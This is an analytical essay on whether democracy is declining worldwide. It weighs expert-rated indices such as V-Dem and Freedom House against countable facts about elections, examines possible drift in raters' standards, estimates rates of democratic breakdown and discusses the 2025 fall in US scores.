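Most of the evidence for a worldwide decline comes from experts' judgments, so it depends on whether those experts have kept the same standards over the years. Andrew Little of the University of California, Berkeley, and Anne Meng of the University of Virginia doubt that the standards stayed the same. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they looked for the decline in facts that take little judgment to record and found almost no sign of it. Their article led to an exchange in the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*, with replies from V-Dem's researchers, Freedom House and Treisman.

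### What the countable facts show

Leaders who ban opponents, control the media or put loyalists in charge of elections usually do so to stay in power. If more of them were succeeding, Little and Meng argue, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections and winning by wider margins. They tested this with several existing datasets, most of which run from 1980 to about 2020:

| Fact counted | Trend |
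|---|---|
| Elections the ruling party loses | More losses from 1980 to 2000, no clear trend since |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Generally falling, so winners dominate less |
| Ruling party's time in power | Roughly flat, once a few very long-lived autocratic parties are set aside |
| Countries where the executive controls every lawmaking chamber | Over 70% before 1990, then lower, with a slight rise to about 55% around 2010 |
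| Elections in which several parties compete and win seats | Rising |
| Legal opposition parties and a choice on the ballot | Large rise in the 1990s, stable since |
| Suspended elections, broken term limits and opposition boycotts | Rare, and stable for 20 years |
| Constitutional term limits | Flat in recent decades |
| Constitutional rules for removing or replacing a leader | Rising slightly |
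| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits | No clear trend from 2000 to 2018 |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

The number of journalists in jail is the only measure that clearly worsened over the last decade of the data. The term-limit figures are more reassuring for democracies than the table suggests, because every attempt to stay past the last permitted term took place in an authoritarian or hybrid regime. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times, tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34.

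Little and Meng also combined twelve indicators into a simple index, leaving out the figures on journalists and on attempts to evade term limits. The index was close to its highest level ever in 2020. It had been roughly flat for 20 years among both democracies and autocracies, so gains in one group were not hiding losses in the other. When they weighted countries by population, the index fell from about 2018, but the fall largely disappeared when they left out India and China.

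V-Dem's country average has continued to fall since 2020. Little and Meng's data do not cover the most recent years, so they cannot show whether this later decline is real.

### Why raters might have become harsher

V-Dem's statistical model corrects for strict and lenient experts, but it assumes that each expert is equally strict from year to year. Little and Meng describe what happens if all experts change together:

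measured change = real change + change in the bias that raters share

If democracy is stable but every expert becomes slightly harsher, the average score falls.

Little and Meng suggest several reasons why expert ratings might have fallen without a real decline in democracy. Phones and social media expose abuses that would once have gone unnoticed, so the same amount of wrongdoing now produces more reports. Experts may also take a given abuse more seriously than they did twenty years ago. Some may be alarmed by events in the United States and look for the same pattern elsewhere. The people most worried about democracy may also be the most willing to rate it.

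The political scientist Christopher Fariss made a similar argument in 2014, that human rights ratings had become harsher because monitors had become better at finding abuses. Attention to backsliding has certainly grown. In one collection of reported events, the average number of events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. But Little and Meng acknowledge that this could also be because there was more backsliding to report.

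Treisman, in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (2024), adds three habits of mind that could lead people to exaggerate the danger. People tend to think an event is likely if they can easily picture it, and a coup is easier to picture than ordinary politics. They also read too much into warning signs. Civil wars often follow political polarization, but most polarized countries do not have civil wars, just as most people with a persistent cough do not have throat cancer. Finally, bad news affects people more strongly than good news.

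Treisman says he has no evidence that these habits explain current fears about democracy. The habits also explain exaggerated forecasts better than they explain low ratings, because V-Dem experts judge matters such as how often the government harassed journalists last year and don't have to estimate the chance of a collapse.

### What elections and constitutions leave out

The main reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), came from ten researchers connected with V-Dem, including Knutsen, Marquardt and Lindberg. They argue that Little and Meng's facts are poor at detecting executive aggrandizement, because scheduled multiparty elections can continue while it happens. Successful autocrats now avoid obvious violations, so the absence of such violations is weaker evidence of democracy than it used to be. On this view, the countable facts are also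 biased, and the bias has grown over time.

Many of the indicators also make a perfect score easy to get. The index of legislative competition gives its top score whenever the largest party has less than 75 percent of the seats. A legislature where that party has 74 percent, enough in many countries to rewrite the constitution, therefore gets the same score as one where it has 40 percent.

Knutsen and colleagues show that the combined index produces strange results for individual countries. China had a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four of the twelve indicators had data for it and all four were easy to satisfy. Turkey's best year was 1980, when the army seized power. Little and Meng reply in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that they built the index to summarize world trends and had warned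 against using it to score countries. This is a reasonable defense, since China's score could be far too high every year without affecting the trend.

Missing data is a more serious problem. The median country-year lacks two of the twelve indicators, and 43 percent of country-years lack at least a quarter of them. Knutsen and colleagues found that data was more likely to be missing where V-Dem's EDI was falling, so the world averages tend to leave out the countries with the most backsliding. This argument uses V-Dem's own scores, but it is not circular, because experts becoming harsher about every country would not make scores fall more where election data happens to be missing.

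Knutsen and colleagues also argue that facts and judgments are not easy to separate. In a dataset that supplied many of the election facts, two people coding the same case agreed 83 percent of the time on average, but only 58 percent on the hardest question. Even perfect agreement would not guarantee accuracy. Everyone would agree on which countries have "democratic" in their official names, but a measure based on names would count North Korea as a democracy. The philosopher of science Sharon Crasnow takes up this problem in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025), which distinguishes three aspects of objectivity and proposes a new way of understanding the term.

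Little and Meng point out that none of their critics disputes the main finding, that electoral competition has held steady. They ask why leaders who have weakened rights and courts are not staying in power longer. Among the possible answers they consider are that leaders are not attacking democracy more often than before, and that the attacks backfire because voters punish leaders for them.

A third possibility is that governments have become less popular for other reasons. If voters are angrier about prices or corruption than they were in 2000, ruling parties should now be losing more often. A steady rate of defeat would then mean that incumbents had gained an unfair advantage that offset their unpopularity. Little and Meng raise this possibility but know of no evidence for it. Comparing how often equally unpopular governments lost in each period would help test it.

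### Predicting expert scores from facts

Another study in the exchange, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), uses countable facts in a way that avoids some of these problems. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues collected 26 facts about each country, such as parties' vote shares and whether power had changed hands. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on how those facts matched expert scores before 2000. They then used it to predict scores for 2000 to 2022 from the facts alone. Since the model learned only from older ratings, any recent pessimism among experts could not affect its predictions.

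The table shows the average across 167 countries, with both indices on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | 2005 | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's EDI, actual | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.494 |
| V-Dem's EDI, predicted from facts | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, actual | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted from facts | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.641 |

The predictions match V-Dem's scores almost exactly until about 2012. After that, the actual EDI falls by 0.037 while the predicted one rises slightly. The prediction does fall by about 0.01 after 2017, which Weitzel and colleagues take as evidence that backsliding is real but began later and was milder than the experts' scores indicate. Little and Meng object that so small a change is well within the margin of error. Two of the study's four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed V-Dem's reply, so the study is hard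 to dismiss as the work of people hostile to expert ratings.

The gap between the actual and predicted scores could come from harsher raters or from real damage that the 26 facts do not capture. It is especially large in several countries, including Hungary, India, Turkey, Thailand and the Philippines. In several of these countries, an elected leader has been accused of weakening democracy by less visible means. A gap there would be consistent with V-Dem's explanation, but these countries have also had the heaviest news coverage of backsliding, so the pattern fits both explanations.

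### Testing V-Dem's experts for drift

Knutsen and colleagues accept that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, V-Dem's model probably could not correct for it. They therefore looked for indirect signs that this had happened.

The EDI clearly fell in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022, clearly rose in 11, and did not clearly change in more than 100. The declines were concentrated in certain areas, such as censorship and the repression of civic groups, while scores for vote buying and the capacity of election authorities were among the least likely to fall. This is good evidence against a large, general drift toward pessimism among experts, which should have lowered scores nearly everywhere. But a drift of a few hundredths of a point could have affected every country without showing up in this test, because it would be too small to count as a clear change in most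 of them.

They also checked whether countries' scores had begun to move together, as they might if one mood affected all raters. Yearly changes were less alike than in the past. But lowering every country's score by the same amount would leave the differences between countries unchanged and show up only in the average yearly change. Knutsen and colleagues found that average to be minuscule, but a drift that is minuscule in any one year could still add up to enough to matter for the world average.

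Experts can revise their old ratings, so Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 releases to see whether experts had been lowering them. Fewer than 1.4 percent had changed their scores on any question, and the changes had no consistent direction. This does not rule out a false decline, which would appear if experts judged 2023 by a stricter standard than they had used for 2012 and left the 2012 rating alone. Lowering the ratings for all years equally would not create a false decline.

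Finally, they looked at where experts disagree. Experts disagreed more in recent years and in less democratic countries about whether an election was "free and fair," but their disagreement about whether parties boycotted an election, a fairly factual question, followed no pattern. This suggests that vague questions are more open to bias than specific ones, and most of V-Dem's questions are specific.

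Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts to rate selected years going back to 1900, to help them see the present in a longer perspective. Their ratings could also allow a better test of whether experts' standards have changed. If new experts rated 2012 lower than other experts did at the time, standards would probably have risen.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, report the first experiment on the experts. In 2024, 334 experts, about a fifth of those working that year, answered a short survey. About 88 percent thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68 percent expected further decline. Experts who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about their own country.

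To find out whether one view caused the other, the researchers varied the order of the questions at random. About half the experts had to think about world democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest did so afterward. The researchers also asked about the quality of the country's restaurants, which should have nothing to do with world democracy. Answers ran from 0 (much worse) to 1 (much better):

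| Trend in the expert's own country | Asked about the world afterward | Asked about the world first | Difference (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect on views of restaurants was statistically significant, but the effect on views of democracy was small enough to be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues infer that gloom can affect experts' views on other subjects but not on the one they know best. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on democracy. They calculate that it would have detected a true difference of 0.05 only about a third of the time. The treatment was also weak, because a question about world democracy gives experts no new information, and they had been reading about its decline for years.

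They also compared the survey answers with the ratings the same experts had given V-Dem for 2012 and 2023. Among experts on the same country, those who were more pessimistic about the world recorded larger declines. On V-Dem's liberal democracy questions, going from the most pessimistic answer about the world to the most optimistic was associated with a difference in recorded change of 0.09 of each question's range. On a scale from 0 (most pessimistic) to 1 (most optimistic), the average expert's answer was 0.18, which is 0.32 below the neutral point of 0.5. The typical expert therefore recorded a decline about 0.03 larger (0.32 × 0.09) than a neutral one would have.

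Marquardt and colleagues conclude that pessimism about the world plays a minor role at most. This is true of any single country's rating, but 0.03 is not minor for the world average, which has moved only a few hundredths. The figure is only a correlation, though, and some experts may be pessimistic about the world because of what they have seen in the country they study.

In their rejoinder, written before this experiment, Little and Meng praised the tests then available, including two by other researchers. In one, people more interested in rating democracy were no more pessimistic than others. In the other, ratings made after particular events were no gloomier. But Little and Meng argued that none of these tests directly measured a bias that all raters share and that grows over time. The 2025 experiment comes closer, but it tests how experts respond to a question on one day and doesn't measure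 how their standards change over ten years.

### Language models as raters

A rater that doesn't have human moods might help show whether expert ratings record real decline or growing pessimism. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1, answer 54 of V-Dem's questions for 171 countries. They gave each model the exact wording from V-Dem's codebook and no examples.

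Both models' ratings broadly matched the experts' on which features of a country were strong or weak. Within a country, the average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. The match was almost perfect in countries such as Denmark and Switzerland, where the experts agree with one another. It was weakest in poorer and less democratic countries, such as Rwanda and Libya, where the experts disagree most.

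Each model differed from the experts in a consistent direction. GPT-4o gave lower scores than the experts in about 80 percent of countries, by 0.28 points on average, while Llama gave higher scores in 97 percent of countries, by 0.5 points on average. Most questions are scored from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. The average of the two models' scores was about 0.1 points from the experts' scores.

This last result does not prove that the experts are right. The two models' errors happened to cancel out because they ran in opposite directions, and a different pair might have been biased in the same direction. Weidmann and colleagues warn that nobody can know a model's bias in advance.

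The study also covers only 2023, whereas the dispute is about whether standards have changed over time. Having one model rate every year since 2000 would be more relevant but still not decisive, because models are trained on the same journalism and scholarship that experts read, and backsliding gets far more attention in recent writing than in older writing. Both models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may have been trained on more information about Rwanda, but they would still have this problem.

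### Freedom House and American allies

Critics also accuse Freedom House of favoring countries friendly to the United States, whose government has long supplied much of its funding. In 2016, the political scientist Nils Steiner tested whether differences between Freedom House's scores and those of other indices were related to countries' ties to the United States. He found strong evidence of favoritism up to 1988 and weaker, less consistent evidence after that. This comparison cannot show whether any favoritism came from the funding or from a shared political outlook.

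Constant favoritism toward allies would make their scores too high but would not produce a worldwide decline. Recent scores also don't fit a simple pattern of favoritism. Hungary's score has fallen steeply even though it belongs to NATO, and Freedom House rates the change in Turkey, another NATO member, much more harshly than the facts Weitzel and colleagues use would predict.

Changes in Freedom House's methods are a bigger concern for the trend. Weitzel and colleagues found that its scores matched their predictions well until 2005 and then fell sharply below them. By 2022 the gap was 0.115, more than twice V-Dem's. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions, began publishing more detailed scores and raised the number of analysts from 14 to 23. By the 2023 edition it had 128. Its unbroken run of years with more declines than gains began in 2006, so at least part of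 the early decline could come from stricter scoring.

Gorokhovskaia (2024), a research director at Freedom House, explains its disagreement with Little and Meng differently. She argues in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that Freedom House's ratings cover civil liberties as well as elections. That could explain much of the gap, because countable facts capture liberties worst. But Freedom House also rated civil liberties before 2005, when its scores and the countable facts agreed. For this explanation to hold, liberties would have to have started declining separately from elections at about the time the methods changed.

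### How much drift would erase the decline?

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for the average country peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10 percent, or about 0.041. Growing pessimism shared by the experts would account for the whole decline if it lowered the index by about 0.003 a year over those 13 years. V-Dem's finding that the decline is statistically significant does not rule this out, because its margins of error reflect disagreement among experts, not a bias they all share.

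Even smaller changes in the scores behind the index can make it drift. If experts lowered the scores for clean elections, association, expression and the liberal component by 0.02 each, the LDI of the invented democracy used earlier would fall by 0.041. A weaker country, with 0.60 for clean elections, 0.70 for association and expression, and 0.65 for the liberal component, would need a drop of about 0.04 in each for the same fall.

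On a question scored from 0 to 4, a drop of 0.02 to 0.04 of the range is 0.08 to 0.16 of a point. That is what would happen if between one in twelve and one in six answers were a single step harsher than they would have been in 2012. (V-Dem's model does not convert answers into scores this directly, so the figures are only a guide.)

A drift of this size is plausible. It is close to the 0.03 difference between pessimistic and neutral experts in Marquardt and colleagues' data, and to the gap of about 0.05 that had opened between V-Dem's EDI and the facts by 2022, although some of that gap is probably real damage that the facts don't capture. The evidence does not show that such a drift happened, but none of the tests so far could have ruled it out.

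The same drift would make little difference to the largest declines:

| | Recorded fall in the LDI | Fall left after removing a drift of 0.041 |
|---|---|---|
| Average country since 2012 | 0.041 | none |
| India since 2008 | 0.309 | 0.27 |
| Hungary | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Drift would explain only 9 percent of Hungary's fall. Even if it were twice as large there, a fall of about 0.37 would remain.

A downward drift of 0.003 a year in the ratings is too small to start an episode of autocratization by itself. But it could push a country with a real decline of 0.08 past the threshold of 0.1, and keep a country with a real improvement of 0.12 from reaching it. The true number of autocratizing countries could therefore be somewhat lower than V-Dem's count of 44, and the number of democratizing countries somewhat higher than its count of 18.

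All of this assumes that the drift is the same everywhere. Experts might be especially harsh on countries that the news already describes as backsliding, and Hungary is the best-known example in Europe. But to explain Hungary's whole decline, their bias would have to be about eleven times as large as the bias needed to explain the whole global decline. The experts would also have to be wrong about changes that anyone can check, such as the transfer of hundreds of news outlets to Orbán's allies.

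## How often democracies decline, and how often decline ends in breakdown

Harsher ratings may explain part of the fall in the world's average score, but they cannot explain every case in which a democracy clearly declined or collapsed. Studies of those cases disagree about how often declining democracies survive, mostly because they count different things. About three-quarters survive by one count, and fewer than a quarter by another.

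A base rate for democratic decline can vary greatly with the event counted, the countries considered at risk, and the period covered. V-Dem scores 179 countries, and Nord and colleagues list 44 of them, or 25 percent, as autocratizing in 2025. Of those 44, 16 were already autocracies when their declines began, and 15 have become autocracies since. The other 13 are still democracies, and they make up 15 percent of the world's 87 democracies. Only ten of the 44 countries were new to the list. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators note that the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) changed by a statistically significant amount in just four countries between 2024 and 2025, about 2 percent of the total.

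This section distinguishes four events: the start of an episode of autocratization, the loss of V-Dem's liberal democracy rating, the loss of Freedom House's Free status, and breakdown.

### How often a decline begins

In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) applied V-Dem's episode rules to every democracy from 1900 to 2019 and found 96 episodes of autocratization in 64 countries. Counting each democracy once for every year it was not already in decline gives 4,374 country-years. On average, about 2.2 percent of these democracies began a substantial decline each year.

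That rate is far below the 15 percent of democracies now in decline, because a decline usually lasts several years. The 96 episodes covered 516 country-years, an average of a little over five years each. If about 2 percent of democracies enter a decline each year and stay in it for five years, roughly 11 percent will be declining at any one time. The present share is moderately above that long-run level.

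Declines have become more common since the Cold War. Of the 96 episodes, 59 began after 1992, or about 2.3 a year, compared with 0.4 a year before. Most of that increase comes from growth in the number of democracies. Boese and colleagues note that the two periods contain similar numbers of country-years at risk, although the first lasted 93 years and the second 27. If the numbers were equal, the rate per democracy rose from about 1.7 percent a year to about 2.7 percent, a much smaller increase than the nearly sixfold rise in the yearly count.

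Western countries used to be the main exception. In the data up to 2019, Boese and colleagues single out only one recent Western decline, which began in the United States in 2016. V-Dem has since recorded declines beginning in Greece (2020), the United Kingdom (2021), Italy (2022) and the United States again (2024). That is four declines in six years among the 22 countries of V-Dem's Western Europe and North America region, or about 3 percent a year, which is no lower than the rate for the whole world since the Cold War. Portugal and Cyprus have also come at least three-quarters of the way to the threshold for a decline.

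Four cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate. The British and Italian declines also crossed the threshold only in the latest data, so a modest drift in experts' standards could be why they crossed it. Still, the recent record gives little support to the idea that rich, old democracies rarely begin to decline.

### How often a decline ends in breakdown

Once a decline has begun, the record is much worse. Boese and colleagues report that democracy survived in only 19 episodes, or 23 percent. The percentage looks wrong at first, because 19 is 20 percent of 96. But 12 of the episodes were still under way at the end of 2019, so Boese and colleagues divided 19 by the 84 that had finished. Their published totals and percentages imply the following figures for each period:

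| | Began 1900–1992 | Began 1993–2019 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 37 | 59 | 96 |
| Ended in breakdown | 29 | 36 | 65 |
| Ended with democracy intact | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Still under way at the end of 2019 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Survival rate among finished episodes | 22% | 23% | 23% |

A decline was no more likely to end in breakdown after the Cold War than before it. Declines simply became more frequent.

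Leaving out the 12 unfinished episodes is reasonable, but their outcomes could change the overall survival rate. It would be 20 percent if all 12 ended in breakdown and 32 percent if democracy survived in all of them. At least two should count as survivals. Brazil is still a democracy and its scores are rising, and American democracy outlasted Trump's first term, although its scores did not fully recover.

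A democracy has broken down under this rule only if it becomes a closed autocracy, holds at least one election as an electoral autocracy, or remains an electoral autocracy for five years. A country that V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy for only a year or two between elections does not count as having broken down.

Boese and colleagues also found that countries with strong judicial constraints on the executive and a longer history of democracy were less likely to begin declining, and less likely to break down if they did. Democratic neighbors were associated with surviving a decline but not with avoiding one. These correlations do not prove that strong courts save democracies, because a government that has not yet managed to weaken the courts may be less of a threat to democracy.

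More recently, Nord and colleagues found that 28 of the 44 countries now autocratizing were democracies when their declines began, and that 15 of those 28, or 54 percent, have broken down. They conclude that a democracy that begins to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive. That may be true, but the 54 percent is poor evidence for it, because it covers only declines still under way.

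The figure is too low in one respect because it counts the 13 countries that are still democracies as having survived, though their declines have not ended. V-Dem identified eight of the 13 only this year or last, so most have had little time to break down.

In another respect the figure is too high, because the list overrepresents long declines. A country leaves the list when its decline stops, but one whose democracy has broken down stays on it as long as its score keeps falling. Serbia became an autocracy in V-Dem's data in 2014 and Hungary in 2018, and both are still on the list. South Korea, where democracy survived President Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in 2024, is not.

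The 54 percent breakdown rate describes the current list and is not the chance that a new decline will end in breakdown, because it omits countries that have left the list. Eleven countries left in the 2026 report, and four of them (Guyana, Mauritius, Mongolia and South Korea) are democracies today. If all four were democracies when their declines began, including them would lower the rate to 15 of 32, or 47 percent. Some of the others that left are now autocracies and may have begun as democracies. Including any that did would raise the rate again.

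V-Dem's list separates declines that followed a period of stability from declines that came soon after a democratic opening. Of the 14 countries with recent openings that were democracies at some point, ten (71 percent) no longer are. If all 14 were democracies when their declines began, the other 14 declining democracies had been stable beforehand, and only five of those (36 percent) have broken down. Part of the gap exists because several of the declines in stable countries, including the British, Italian and American ones, are new. But the gap also fits Boese and colleagues' finding that a longer history of democracy helps a democracy survive.

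### Why the survival figures conflict

Brownlee and Miao found that 73 percent of backsliding democracies survived, while Boese and colleagues found that only 23 percent did. The longer period that Boese and colleagues studied does not explain the difference, because the survival rate in their data was also 23 percent for episodes that began after 1992.

The two studies differ most in how they treat sudden collapse. Under V-Dem's episode rules, a coup against a healthy democracy can count as both the start of a decline and a breakdown, because the coup lowers the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) by more than 0.1. Boese and colleagues give the example of Mali, which had held democratic elections for twenty years and seemed about to have its third peaceful transfer of power when soldiers took over in March 2012. They count this as a failure both to avoid decline and to avoid breakdown.

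Brownlee and Miao asked a different question, whether a democracy had backslid before it broke down, so they separated out the 20 breakdowns that had no earlier backsliding. Counting those 20 as declines that ended in breakdown would lower the survival rate from 22 of 30 to 22 of 50.

As Mounk objected, they also counted unfinished declines as survivals. Doing the same with Boese and colleagues' 12 unfinished episodes raises their survival rate after 1992 from 11 of 47 to 23 of 59. With these two changes, most of the gap disappears:

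| Way of counting | Democracies that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brownlee and Miao, as published | 22 of 30 | 73% |
| Brownlee and Miao, with sudden collapses added | 22 of 50 | 44% |
| Boese and colleagues after 1992, with unfinished declines counted as survivals | 23 of 59 | 39% |
| Boese and colleagues after 1992, as published | 11 of 47 | 23% |

The two middle rows are close partly by luck, because other differences remain. Brownlee and Miao's looser test of democracy, which Hungary passed, raises their survival rate. But they measured the net change in the EDI between 2000 and 2019, which lowers the rate by leaving out democracies that declined and recovered in between. Some of the 20 sudden collapses also might not meet V-Dem's rules for an episode.

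The best figure to use depends on the country. If an elected government is gradually weakening the courts and the press, past coups are a poor guide, and a survival rate of 23 percent is probably too pessimistic. A reasonable starting point for such a decline is a risk of breakdown between a quarter (Brownlee and Miao's figure) and a half (Kaufman's), before considering the country's wealth, its courts or the popularity of its leader. Both figures include some declines that were still under way, so the true share ending in breakdown could be higher.

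### How many democracies break down each year

A yearly rate of breakdown has to include all the democracies that could have broken down, whether or not they were already declining. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025), in *Democracy in Decline*, a study of the economic costs of losing democracy, counted 54 breakdowns between 1999 and 2023 under the Regimes of the World (RoW) categories. That is about 2.2 breakdowns a year. With around 90 democracies in the world for most of the period, the rate was roughly 2.4 percent a year. (The number of democracies varied, and the study covers 169 countries rather than all 179, so the decimal should not be taken seriously.)

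Their counts go back to 1964:

| Decade | Transitions to democracy | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1973 | 7 | 4 |
| 1974–1983 | 11 | 8 |
| 1984–1993 | 34 | 4 |
| 1994–2003 | 28 | 13 |
| 2004–2013 | 22 | 22 |
| 2014–2023 | 22 | 24 |

There were three times as many breakdowns from 2014 to 2023 as from 1974 to 1983, but there were also far more democracies that could fail. V-Dem counts only 36 democracies in 1975, so the eight breakdowns in the earlier decade amount to a rate of about 2 percent a year, compared with about 2.6 percent in the later one. The risk to a typical democracy is therefore a little higher than it was fifty years ago. The years around 1990 were unusually safe, so comparisons that start there make the later increase look larger.

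The number of democracies in the world can look stable while many of them are failing, because other countries are becoming democracies. In the latest decade in the table, 22 transitions to democracy nearly offset 24 breakdowns.

Countries also differed widely from the average rate of 2.4 percent. The 54 breakdowns took place in 39 countries, some of which lost democracy two or three times. Another 64 countries stayed democratic for all 25 years, which adds up to 1,600 country-years without a breakdown. All 54 breakdowns happened in the other 650 or so country-years of democracy, at a rate of about 8 percent a year. This split shows that few democracies faced a risk close to the average, but the 8 percent rate can't be used as a forecast because nobody could have sorted the countries this way in 1999.

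The number of countries with breakdowns also depends on the rule used. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt find 34 under the stricter V-Dem episode rules, instead of 39. Over the longer period that Boese and colleagues studied, there were 65 breakdowns in about 4,800 country-years of democracy, or 1.4 percent a year.

The RoW count is higher partly because it includes countries whose EDI stays close to the threshold for democracy. A slip from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a breakdown under RoW, and if the country recovers and slips again, that counts as a second breakdown. Since the 1990s, breakdowns under RoW have been almost as frequent as new declines, although not every decline ends in breakdown, so some of those breakdowns must have involved falls too small to count as an episode of decline.

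### Losing liberal democracy or Free status

The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, or by about 2.3 percent a year. This rate is net of gains, so more than 14 countries must have lost the rating if any gained it. The Seychelles, for instance, was an autocracy when its current episode of democratization began and is now a liberal democracy. If five countries gained the rating over the period, 19 must have lost it, and the gross rate of loss would be about 3 percent a year.

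The net figure also starts from the highest number V-Dem has recorded. Any measurement that begins at a peak will show a decline, so 2.3 percent fairly describes the years since 2009 but may overstate the long-run rate.

Freedom House provides a gross figure, because it followed the same countries over time. Of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005, 11 lost that status at some point in the next twenty years. That is 13 percent, or about 0.7 percent a year. Mali went straight from Free to Not Free after its 2012 coup. Hungary dropped to Partly Free in 2018, and India did in 2020.

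The rate for all Free countries is probably somewhat higher than 0.7 percent. The 87 countries were already Free in 2005, so the figure leaves out any country that became Free later and then lost the status, and newer democracies tend to be less secure. The net change again understates the losses. Free countries made up 46 percent of countries in 2005 and 45 percent in 2025, because other countries became Free and replaced most of those that lost the status.

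Putting the estimates together gives a range of yearly rates. All are rough calculations from published counts:

| Event | Group at risk | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of an episode | Democracies not already in decline | 1900–2019 | 2.2% |
| Start of an episode | Democracies not already in decline | 1993–2019 | 2.7% |
| Loss of liberal democracy rating (net) | Liberal democracies | 2009–2025 | 2.3% |
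| Loss of Free status | Countries rated Free in 2005 | 2005–2025 | 0.7% |
| Breakdown under RoW | All democracies | 1999–2023 | 2.4% |
| Breakdown under the episode rules | All democracies | 1900–2019 | 1.4% |

Losing Free status looks much rarer than breakdown, even though Freedom House's standard for Free is higher than V-Dem's standard for democracy. This is mainly because the two figures cover different groups of countries. The RoW figure includes many weak, recent democracies that Freedom House would call Partly Free, and these have no Free status to lose. Each Freedom House category also covers a wide range of scores, so a country can decline a lot without changing category. The United States, for example, has lost 12 points since 2005 and is still Free.

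### Established democracies that V-Dem no longer rates liberal

None of these groups consists only of old and rich democracies. Six countries that have been democracies for at least 40 years no longer have V-Dem's liberal rating:

| Country | EDI in 2025 | Liberal component in 2025 | Lost the liberal rating | Within the margin of error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.84 | 0.87 | Before 2025 | Yes |
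| Greece | 0.74 | 0.74 | Soon after its decline began in 2020 | No |
| Israel | 0.69 | 0.85 | 2023 | Yes |
| Portugal | 0.82 | 0.87 | 2020, in an older release | No |
| United Kingdom | 0.77 | 0.90 | Before 2025 | Yes |
| United States | 0.74 | 0.75 | 2025 | Yes |

The Portuguese date comes from the V-Dem data that Treisman used, and later revisions may have changed it. The British and Canadian dates are inferred from population figures. The share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies fell from 82 percent to 42 percent in 2025. The United States has about two-fifths of the region's people, so its loss of that rating accounts for the whole fall. If the United Kingdom or Canada had also lost the rating that year, the share would have fallen further.

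Four of the six are close enough to the threshold that they may still be liberal democracies. Only Greece and Portugal are clearly below it.

None of the six is close to losing its status as a democracy. Even Israel, with the lowest EDI of the group, is 0.19 above the cutoff of 0.5, which is more than three times the margin of error on its score. V-Dem's data therefore show a lower grade of democracy in these countries and no breakdown. Levitsky and Way's claim about the United States depends on a different test.

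Countries can also receive the lower grade for different reasons. The United States and Greece fall short on the liberal component, which must be above 0.8. The United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and Portugal meet that threshold, so they must have fallen short on access to justice or on law enforcement. A shift in experts' answers to one or two questions can change a country's label.

Canada, for example, has an LDI of 0.74, the 23rd highest in the world and slightly above Japan's, yet V-Dem rates Japan a liberal democracy and not Canada. Italy also has the liberal rating, though its score of 0.64 ranks 37th. V-Dem's principal investigators call the lines between categories arbitrary and warn that countries on opposite sides of one may be very similar. Voronoi's *Mapped* (2026) reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm with its own democracy index, moved Canada into its top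 ten for 2025. Canada's loss of the liberal rating is therefore weak evidence of serious decline. The same loss is stronger evidence for Greece and the United States, whose LDI scores have each fallen by about 0.2 since their current declines began.

Estimating a rough rate for this group requires a list of countries at risk. One reasonable choice is the 25 countries made up of V-Dem's Western region without Malta, whose earlier rating is uncertain, plus Australia, Israel, Japan and New Zealand. If all of them were liberal democracies in 2009, six losses of that status in 16 years is a rate of about 1.7 percent a year. Counting only Greece and Portugal, the two whose losses are outside the margin of error, lowers the rate to 0.5 percent.

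Over the same 16 years, none of the 25 became an autocracy. Younger liberal democracies did worse. Hungary and Serbia were both liberal democracies around 2009, and V-Dem now classifies both as autocracies. Each had been a democracy for less than 30 years when it broke down. The 25 countries' record is good, but it covers only 400 country-years. Even if each year were independent of the others, that record would be consistent with a true risk of up to about 0.75 percent per country per year.

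## How far US scores fell, and why the indices disagree

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) for the United States fell by 24 percent in 2025, while Freedom House lowered the country's score only from 84 to 81 out of 100. Both organizations assessed the same year and largely the same events, but they convert their judgments into scores differently, which explains much of the gap.

### What V-Dem recorded

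The US score was 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues report that the 2025 fall was the largest one-year drop in their US data, which begin in 1789. The US fell from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. The change in rank looks especially dramatic because many countries have similar scores. Only 0.05 separates Spain, in 21st place, from the United Kingdom, in 30th.

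The fall also cost the country its liberal democracy rating, though by less than the margin of error.

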